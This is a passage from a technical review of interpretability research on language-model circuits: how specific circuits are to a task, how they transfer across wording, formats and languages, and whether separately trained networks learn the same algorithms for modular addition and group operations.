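Addition has some components of its own. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. In the first version of the study, they also split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two unshared parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the addition-only part lowered performance by about 83 points on addition and about 18 on other tasks. Ablating the shared part lowered it by about 97 points on addition and about 38 on other tasks. Across tasks, the unshared part made up 15–30% of a circuit, and for ARC and CopyColors it was much less specific than for addition.

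IOI is an exception in the other direction. In Gemma 2 2B, its circuit had no specificity gap even when it consisted of neurons, because ablating the circuit hardly affected the task. (The logic task had no gap either, but the model was close to guessing on it and had little accuracy to lose.)

Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which express the residual stream as a combination of a few active features. They found 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples, and ablating these left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each example instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, making that name more than 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The comparison is uneven, because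 each example's top 10% contains at least four times as many features as the recurring set. Still, keeping only the units that recur can evidently discard the part of a circuit that does the task.

Overall, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits in this model:

| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Consistency | 91–100% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap (% of normal accuracy) | −0.2 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
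| Average circuit size | about 24 | 2,242 | 226 |

Features were more consistent than neurons mostly because of addition, where consistency was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. These results are preliminary, since they cover one model and one family of autoencoders. In one layer, the autoencoder also fails to capture 53% of the variation in the residual stream. This remainder stays in place during ablation, so it could still carry information needed for the task.

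### Two methods, two circuits

The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

EAP-IG and RelP credit components for different effects. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG because a near-zero gradient at the original prompt can make an important component look irrelevant. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the original. RelP treats attention patterns and the normalisation factor as constants when calculating the gradient. It therefore gives a component no credit for changing where later heads attend, which is how the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit mainly work. This may be one reason why RelP's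 component circuits lie in later layers than EAP-IG's.

A method that gives high scores to the same components on every prompt will make tasks look similar. Suppose 50 components always score highly, and each task adds 20 of its own. Two circuits of 70 components would then share 50 out of 90, which gives an index of 0.56 even if the 50 are not specific to either task. Ablating EAP-IG circuits did far more damage than ablating random sets, so the shared components are not just an artefact of scoring, but this does not show that they do the same job in each task.

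Measured overlap also depends on how often a component must recur to be counted. With RelP, the average index for two tasks was about 0.38 when components had to appear in half the examples, and almost zero when they had to appear in all of them. Researchers should therefore compare the overlap they report with the overlap between unrelated tasks, using the same method and thresholds.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found less overlap between circuits. It compared tasks that test the rules of a language with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. The circuits for the two kinds of task seldom overlapped, and MLP blocks accounted for most of the overlap that did exist. The other study also found that MLP blocks accounted for much of the overlap.

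### Three explanations for overlap

The shared components may be running a common algorithm, carrying out the same step on different content. The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium seem to do this when they copy "Mary" in one task and "blue" in another. Merullo and colleagues favour this explanation for their two tasks. In the first version of their study, Li and Subramani objected that CopyColors, which resembles the Colored Objects task, overlapped about as much with unrelated tasks such as addition. But MLP blocks accounted for most of the overlap they measured, whereas the 78% figure counts only attention heads, which weakens the objection.

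**General infrastructure.** Almost any text may need the same early processing. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks store knowledge, turn tokens into useful representations and adjust information about position. A component that does this would appear in both tasks' circuits even if the tasks had no algorithm in common, just as two unrelated programs depend on the same operating system.

Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, so one MLP block can have many unrelated roles. Addition and IOI might then use different neurons in the same block. The neuron circuits support this explanation, since the Jaccard index between any two tasks' circuits was at most 0.19, except for the two ARC sets.

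But neuron circuits could also be specific for less interesting reasons. Each task has its own prompt format, and a neuron that responds to the word "Compute" could seem specific to addition without doing any arithmetic. Circuit size also matters. In Gemma 2 2B, the CopyColors circuit has about 6,900 neurons and the other circuits average about 1,200, so removing the CopyColors circuit is a much larger intervention. Size cannot explain the result for addition, because the addition circuit is smaller than most of the others, yet removing it damages addition far more than removing the others does.

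Li and Subramani also defend reuse. Calling low specificity a failure assumes that each task should have its own circuit, but models may instead generalise by applying a small set of operations, such as copying and retrieval, to new tasks. The shared part would then be worth studying for its own sake.

Some evidence links shared units to generalisation. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared sums written in digits with the same sums in words. Across 13 models, those whose circuits for the two formats overlapped more were more accurate on sums in English words, with a correlation of 0.75. We would expect this if models generalise by reusing circuits. However, de Varda and colleagues note that they measured only which units the formats share, not what those units compute, and that they have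 no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy.

### Tests that go beyond overlap

The three explanations can all be true of different components, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Common algorithm | Changing an intermediate signal in one task has the effect predicted from the other |
| General infrastructure | Ablating the component harms almost every task, including ordinary text prediction |
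| Several features in one component | Ablating the right neurons or features harms one task and spares the other |

Merullo and colleagues' intervention is a test of the first kind. A broader test, cross-task faithfulness, runs one task's circuit on another task with the rest of the model ablated. If two tasks use the same mechanism, each task's circuit should also perform the other task.

Hanna and colleagues tried this on nine tasks in GPT-2 small, using for each task the smallest circuit they had found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. The components of every pair of circuits overlapped moderately, with a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25, yet in most pairs the circuits could not perform each other's tasks at all.

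A mid-range overlap index is a poor guide to whether one task's circuit will work on another task. One of their tasks is to name the country of a capital ("Tirana, the capital of"), and another is to name the category of an object ("diamonds, and other"). The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, where 1 would match the capital circuit, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other variant.

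Across all pairs, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but this partly reflects the easy cases, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely transfer and nearly identical ones almost always do. The overlap index also counts every connection equally, even though some, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, are often essential.

One-way transfer is hard to interpret. The category circuit is much larger than the others, so it may simply include more of what any task needs. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), such results could mean either that one mechanism contains the other or that the two are distinct but partly overlap.

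Even transfer in both directions can come from a shared last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* compares two tasks that both require a yes-or-no answer, and states that its test cannot separate a shared way of weighing evidence from a shared way of producing "yes" or "no". The same problem affects CopyColors and ARC, which both require the letter of an option. Their RelP circuits overlapped more than those of most other pairs, with an index of 0.46 to 0.86. Testing one of these tasks with a different answer format would help show how much of the overlap comes from choosing a letter.

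### Does a shared head do the same thing?

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) kept the facts in a prompt fixed and changed only the task. Each prompt stated which arrows exist between three points, A, B and C. One task was to determine whether there is a path from A to B to C, and the other was to determine whether an arrow goes directly from A to C.

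Researchers slightly changed one head's output and measured how later components responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the instruction more than doubled the first head's influence on one later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and moved its influence on another from −0.0145 to 0.0010. The same components were present in both tasks but affected one another differently.

Mohapatra and Bassett then edited an early activation in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B so that the model reported a different fact from the one the instruction asked for. The same heads began to respond to the new fact. To check whether the connection between two heads had also changed, they fitted one linear map to the heads' behaviour before the edit and another to their behaviour after it. They then used the maps to predict how the later head would respond to a separate change in the earlier one. In Gemma, the map fitted to the condition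 being tested had a 53.6% lower error than the average of the two maps. In Qwen, its error was only 5.0% lower, which is much weaker evidence that the edit changed the connection.

These results show that a shared head can respond to different information in different tasks, but they do not rule out a common algorithm. A head that reads whichever fact the instruction specifies would respond to different facts in the two tasks while performing the same operation. Researchers have to state in advance what they think the head does and test that description in both tasks to tell whether the operation changed or only the information.

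### Editing a model by changing components

Low specificity is a problem for anyone who wants to change one behaviour without affecting the rest of the model. Some editing methods change a stored fact by altering the weights of particular MLP blocks. Li and Subramani warn that if many tasks depend on those blocks, an edit may have wider effects than intended. They cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that locating a fact does not straightforwardly show where to edit it. They also cite *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that edits often affect more than their target.

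Li and Subramani's experiments do not measure the side effects of such edits. Setting dozens of components to zero is far more destructive than a small change to one weight matrix, which might leave most of a block's other functions intact. The results apply most directly to methods that remove or disable whole components and, according to Li and Subramani, less to methods that steer a model along a direction in its activations.

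Choosing neurons instead of components reduces but does not eliminate the damage to other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks each lost an average of 26–31% of their normal accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was ablated. Consistency is also low. Most of the neurons that matter for one example do not recur in the task's other examples, so an edit based on a few prompts may fail on new ones.

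It might be better to look for components that matter much more for the target task than for other tasks, as Li and Subramani suggest. The addition-only components in Llama-3.2-3B are one such set, although removing them still lowered scores on other tasks by about 18 points. Anyone editing the model would therefore have to test unrelated tasks as well as new examples of the target task, and check that backup components do not restore the behaviour.

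## Does a circuit carry over to new wording, formats and languages?

Researchers usually find a circuit using one narrow set of prompts, so it may not explain how the model handles the same task when the wording changes. Swapping common words for rare ones made little difference in the Pythia circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, but larger changes often matter. Attention heads tend to carry over to new wording and even to new languages, but the connections between them and the signals they pass on do so less reliably.

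### When both names are repeated

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small supposedly discards repeated names, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues had tested only the full model on such prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuit itself on two new kinds of prompt in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). DoubleIO prompts mention Mary a second time, in a sentence such as "Mary was happy", before John gives the drink. TripleIO prompts mention her a third time. The table gives the logit difference for the full model, for the original 26-head circuit with everything else ablated, and for an extended circuit they found later.

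| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model did worse with each extra "Mary", but the original circuit still did well. On TripleIO prompts, the circuit's logit difference was 2.6 times the model's, so the circuit is not faithful to the model on these prompts.

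The circuit did well because of how the researchers tested it. They ablated every connection outside the circuit, and in the original circuit the duplicate-token heads get their input only from the second "John". The isolated circuit therefore could not detect that "Mary" was repeated too, and it always steered away from "John". S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking" and stress that the full model does not solve the task this way.

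They then repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find out what the full model does. The same 26 heads mattered, and no others had a large enough effect to join the circuit. The original circuit lacked only the input from the extra mentions of "Mary". Restoring it meant adding 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. These edges make the circuit worse at the task, because the inhibition heads partly suppress "Mary" as well, but they bring its behavior closer to the model's. The extended circuits recover just under 80% of the model's logit difference.

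This does not explain how the model still prefers "Mary" on DoubleIO prompts, with a probability of about 89% against "John". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably helps. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. So the heads carry over to the new prompts, but the rule of discarding repeated names does not describe what they do there.

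### Families of prompts

The same heads can also receive different information on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model.

A head attends more strongly from one position to another when the vectors at the two positions match well along certain directions set by the head's weights. ACC++ identifies the earlier components that wrote along those directions. It subtracts their contributions one at a time, starting with the most important, until the head's attention to that position falls below a threshold. Each subtracted contribution is called a signal, and the method then repeats the process for the heads that produced it. Two circuits count as similar only if they share the connections and the directions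 of the signals.

Franco and colleagues varied the order of the names in IOI prompts and used 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller groups, which followed the wording. A variation that barely affects the circuit in one model may therefore change it in another.

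The two groups in GPT-2 small share many signals, but name mover 9.9 receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last word, so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this cue would pick out the wrong person, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure.

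These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether the description fits the text that activates the signal. The grouping does not depend on the descriptions. It suggests that results from experiments with a single name order, such as Gong and colleagues' measurements of the backup heads, may apply to only one of the two groups.

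### Transfer between versions of a task

Circuits can differ in their signals or edges and still work equally well on each other's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by finding a circuit for one version of a task and running it on another. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. One IOI variant has three people instead of two. The tasks include entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and has to recall what one box contains.

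The experiments used GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept the top 5% of edges in each circuit. A transfer counted as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise would explain.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
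| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the overall rate mostly reflects that task. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence always transferred, but only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs transferred both ways. In one of the largest drops, Qwen's entity-binding circuit for recalling the first object fell from a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

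Edge overlap would not have predicted most of these failures. The median overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

The noise estimate came from resampling the test prompts, not from repeating the search, so unstable searches could explain some of the smaller failures, but probably not a fall from 0.93 to 0.27. In the Pythia experiments, repeated searches found circuits with different edges, but the circuits were almost equally accurate on one another's prompts.

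Searching on a mixture of variants can hide the problem, because a circuit that is faithful on every version of a task may combine several mechanisms. The researchers ran the search on Llama with an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts and found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found on each task separately scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's prompts, so Llama uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit.

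The study proposes grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one before the search. This largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. For the other pairs, circuits from these groups did not show consistently clearer differences than circuits from random groups.

### From symbols to prose

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tested a much larger change of format. The researchers used strings of repeated letters, in which only the number and order of Bs and Cs varied, to choose eight attention heads in Pythia-410M. They chose the heads that most affected how the numbers of Bs and Cs shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no".

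The researchers then ablated the same heads, which had been chosen on symbols, while the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and judged whether more of them supported one state than the other. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points from its normal level of 77%, roughly half the 15.2-point drop from ablating eight heads chosen on the written reports. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

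Some of this effect may come from heads that only help produce "yes" or "no". Another experiment in the study shows that the answer words matter. Heads chosen with "various" and "successful" as the answers removed 77% of the effect of the letter counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Choosing new heads for each pair of answers raised these figures to 81% and 64%.

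### Addition with longer numbers

If a circuit changes between versions of a task, the model may also be less reliable on some of them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed using the similarity of circuits to predict this. Sun's method does not choose which edges belong to a circuit. It scores every edge by how much ablating it harms performance on a subtask, then compares the rankings for two subtasks with Spearman's correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. A model is stable on a task if

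average of ρ(subtask 1, subtask 2) > ε

where the average is over random pairs of subtasks and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If there are several ways of dividing the task into subtasks, the condition must hold for all of them.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, split into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. When a correlation of at least 0.6 counted as similar, the subtasks fell into about five families. One family contained sums of two equally long numbers. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number.

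A model with a single general procedure for addition should be equally accurate whichever number comes first. But Gemma was usually more accurate when the longer number came first, and for some pairs of lengths the gap exceeded 20 percentage points. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks belong to one family, which suggests that they share a set of important components, while at thresholds close to 1 each subtask is its own family. The link between circuits and accuracy is only a correlation in one model, so differences between circuits may not cause the errors. Sun reports similar findings for Boolean expressions and sports questions, and finds that chain-of-thought prompting can make circuits more stable.

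### Addition in words

De Varda and colleagues tested whether shared circuits predict success on individual problems when the format changes. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats: numerals, English words, Spanish words and Italian words. For example, "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English.

To find the circuit for a format, the researchers paired each problem with a copy in which plus and minus signs were swapped. They used attribution patching to score how much each MLP neuron at the last token made the model favour its answer to the original over its answer to the copy. The highest-scoring 1% of these neurons formed the circuit. They used the model's own answers, even when wrong, because they wanted to find the neurons the model used rather than those that would have produced the right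 answer.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the English circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the digit circuit. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is far above chance. Formats with more overlap also had higher accuracy. The correlations across models are harder to interpret, because there are only 13 models and a third factor, such as model size, could increase both overlap and accuracy.

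Comparing problems within a single model avoids this objection. De Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons on each worded problem, a measure they call loading. Solved problems had higher average loading than unsolved ones in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. Loading correlated significantly with correctness in 12 models for English (median correlation 0.38), 11 for Spanish (0.32) and 9 for Italian (0.29).

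They also tested the neurons causally by running the copy with swapped signs while giving the digit circuit's neurons their activations from the original problem. On problems the model could solve, this usually moved its preference further towards its original answer.

Low loading predicts failure better than high loading predicts success. Accuracy was close to zero when the digit circuit was hardly engaged. It was higher when the circuit was strongly engaged, but success was still uncertain. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems with low loading and 50% of those with high loading. Predicting an error for every low-loading problem would be right 98% of the time, while predicting a correct answer for every high-loading problem would be right only half the time. The model may engage the circuit and still fail for another reason, such as misreading a number word.

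Part of this asymmetry could reflect how hard the worded formats are. A typical model gets about 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so always predicting an error would be right that often without looking at any circuit. However, loading still predicted correctness in Llama 3.1 8B when de Varda and colleagues used sets of problems of which the model had solved 80% in every format, with correlations of 0.38 for English and Italian and 0.30 for Spanish.

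In these balanced sets, the circuit for any of the four formats predicted accuracy in the other three, as one would expect if the model uses some of the same mechanisms for all four. Whether the model had solved the reference problems correctly mattered more than their format. A digit circuit built only from problems the model had got wrong barely predicted accuracy on problems written in words.

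Entropy is a simpler measure than loading and often predicts errors better. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens just before it answers, so it is high when the model is unsure. In Llama 3.1 8B, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, and entropy for 11.9%. In Spanish the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%, and in Italian 6.0% and 11.1%.

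Loading still added information in all three languages, and it predicted correct answers at least as well as two classifiers trained on the model's activations to do so. But entropy is a better starting point for someone who only wants to flag likely errors. De Varda and colleagues also have no theory of why shared circuits and accuracy are linked, so they cannot say when the link should hold.

### Grammar in different languages

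It is hard to use arithmetic to test whether languages share circuits, because the models solve so few of the Spanish and Italian problems. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) instead tests whether Gemma 2B can continue a sentence with a verb that agrees with its subject, which it can do in both English and Spanish.

In English, head 13.7 writes along a direction in the residual stream that indicates whether the subject is singular or plural. Downstream MLP neurons read this signal. One neuron in layer 13 has a negative activation for singular subjects, which promotes verbs such as "is" and "has", and a positive one for plural subjects, which promotes "are". The same head had a large effect in Spanish.

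Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction they had found on English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model then produced plural verbs for singular subjects, and subtracting the direction had the reverse effect on plural subjects. This is strong evidence that the two languages share the signal as well as the head.

The circuits differ in a later MLP block, which contributes more in Spanish and contains neurons that respond specifically to languages other than English. The researchers found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the choice of verb only for plural subjects.

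Signals are less uniform on the IOI task. Franco and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in a multilingual model, mGPT. The languages shared components, but when the comparison also included signals, the circuits grouped first by sentence template and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree was 0.88, though this was based on only six pairs of languages.

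This is consistent with the shared number signal in Gemma, because ACC++ analyzes the signals that determine where heads attend, whereas head 13.7 writes a signal that MLP neurons turn into a verb. Models could use language-specific cues to find a word, then represent what they found in a form shared across languages.

English and Spanish change the verb to match the subject, but many languages do not. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) compared 29 languages across five model families. Verbs change with the subject throughout the test in 24 languages and not at all in four. The remaining language, English, is in between, with "I speak" but "she speaks".

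Each prompt contained a request for the present tense of a verb and ended with a pronoun and the start of the verb. The researchers copied one head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured how far this moved the model towards the verb ending that fits the first pronoun. They repeated this for every head to map the important heads in each language, then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

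The 24 languages whose verbs change form had similar maps, even when they were not closely related. Their maps were less similar to those of the four languages whose verbs do not change. The English map was more like those of the larger group when the test involved "speaks" than when the verb stayed the same. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends less on the language itself than on whether the verb has to change.

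The contrast between the two groups may be partly an artefact. In Swedish, "I speak" and "she speaks" use the same form, "talar". When two prompts have the same right answer, copying a head's output between them can restore little, so the resulting map could be mostly noise. This could also explain why the maps for the four languages without changing verbs did not resemble one another much. The results are therefore good evidence that languages with changing verbs share heads, but weaker evidence that models use different heads for the other languages.

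Heads that ranked among the top 20 in two languages also had similar attention patterns in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This comparison is coarse because it divides attention only between the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else, with about 70% going to everything else. The experiment with the English direction in Spanish sentences is more informative about what a shared head does, but it covers only two languages. Gidi and colleagues also used artificial grammar exercises and kept only those the model got right, so the heads they found may matter less in ordinary sentences.

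## Do separately trained networks learn the same circuits?

Separately trained networks often solve a task by the same general method, but they rarely implement it with the same components. How similar two networks look also depends on how much detail researchers describe them in. The most thorough comparisons come from very small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where researchers can work out the whole computation.

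### Groups as matrices

Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 10 + 3 = 1. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form another, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

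A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. For the hours on a clock, the matrices can be rotations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use representations (written ρ) to combine two elements a and b in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix for the right answer.
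3. Score each candidate c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix for the inverse of c and taking the trace, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

If c is the right answer, its inverse undoes ab, and the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Take addition modulo 7, where 3 + 5 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. One kind of representation turns each number x into a rotation by kx sevenths of a full turn, where the frequency k is a whole number from 1 to 6. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ, so, leaving out the factor of 2,

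score(c) = cos(2πk(3 + 5 − c)/7)

For c = 1, this is cos(2πk), which is 1 for every k. For any other candidate, 8 − c is not a multiple of 7, and multiplying it by k cannot make it one because 7 is prime. The score is then below 1, so all six frequencies give the right answer. Frequencies k and 7 − k give identical scores, which leaves three distinct ones:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
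|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

Two networks could therefore run the same algorithm, one with k = 1 and the other with k = 3, without sharing any features. A network can also add up the scores for several frequencies, which increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 with k = 1 alone to 3.5 with all three frequencies.

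### The same family, different members

Chughtai and colleagues tested seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of two regular polygons, all shuffles of five and of six objects, and the even shuffles of five objects. They trained MLPs and transformers on each group, with four random seeds. In every case, they found the representations in the networks' weights and concluded that the networks used the algorithm they had proposed. In one network trained on shuffles of five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the 120 logits. Using only that part of the logits lowered the network's test loss by 70%, so the rest seems to have been noise.

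The representations a network learned varied with its random seed. Across 50 seeds for shuffles of five objects, networks most often learned two representations, typically "sign", which records only whether a shuffle is even or odd, and the four-dimensional "standard". Other networks learned different representations or more of them, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

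These 50 networks had the same architecture and task but still differed in their features, which is evidence against strong universality. The results support weak universality because all the networks used representations from one short list. Using seven groups also extends the claim across tasks, since the same three steps would solve tasks as different in appearance as adding remainders and shuffling objects. Each network learned only one group, however, so no single network reused the steps for different tasks. Chughtai and colleagues hope that researchers can eventually compile a "periodic table" of universal features for real tasks.

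### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether the networks share an algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms that both start by placing the numbers around a circle.

The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as in the matrix account. This requires multiplying values that depend on different inputs, which an attention head can do. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. That requires absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute.

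The two algorithms score candidates slightly differently:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, it is 0.62, so the right answer still has the highest score, but by a smaller margin. For 0 + 3, it is only 0.22, because the two points are almost opposite each other, which puts their midpoint close to the centre.

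Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. A transformer with ordinary attention followed the clock algorithm and needed no more than three circles to get every sum right.

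As the strength of attention increased between these two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. They infer from the transition that other networks may use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on the rest.

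The two algorithms still leave many networks unexplained. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of the deeper ones placed the numbers on circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

### Representations or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) raised a second challenge in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated the experiments on shuffles of five and six objects with the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the networks use cosets, which are sets formed by combining every element of a smaller group with the same element of the full group. For example, the shuffles that leave the fifth object in place form a smaller group, and the shuffles that move the first object to fifth place are one of its cosets.

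One neuron might check whether doing shuffle b and then shuffle a moves the first object to fifth place. Suppose the five places have the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The neuron takes the value of the place where b puts the first object and subtracts the value of the place from which a moves an object to fifth. The result is zero only if these are the same place, in which case the combined shuffle moves the first object to fifth. There are 25 such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, and together they identify any of the 120 shuffles.

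Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. For more than 99% of the neurons, they found a set of cosets within which the neuron's response varied less than it did overall, and most neurons hardly varied within a coset. They found no sign that the networks store or multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are 1 and −1. Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For instance, the logits would also match the traces if a network counted how many cosets a candidate shares with the right answer.

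One experiment by Stander and colleagues favours the coset account. Under that account, a neuron needs to signal only whether its input is zero, but the networks' activation function also turns negative inputs into zero. When they replaced it with the absolute value, which is zero only when the input is zero, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both descriptions were right about single neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together. In the standard representation, the matrices move five evenly spaced points onto one another. A neuron that responds to one point's position depends on the representation, but it also gives the same response to all shuffles that move the point to the same place, and those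 shuffles form a coset.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without checking every input. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than an exhaustive check. They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on shuffles of five objects. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for all of them. The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time an exhaustive check takes, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100.

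A guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against the coset account, because the program may have relied on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The earlier interventions are not strong evidence for the account either, because Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm.

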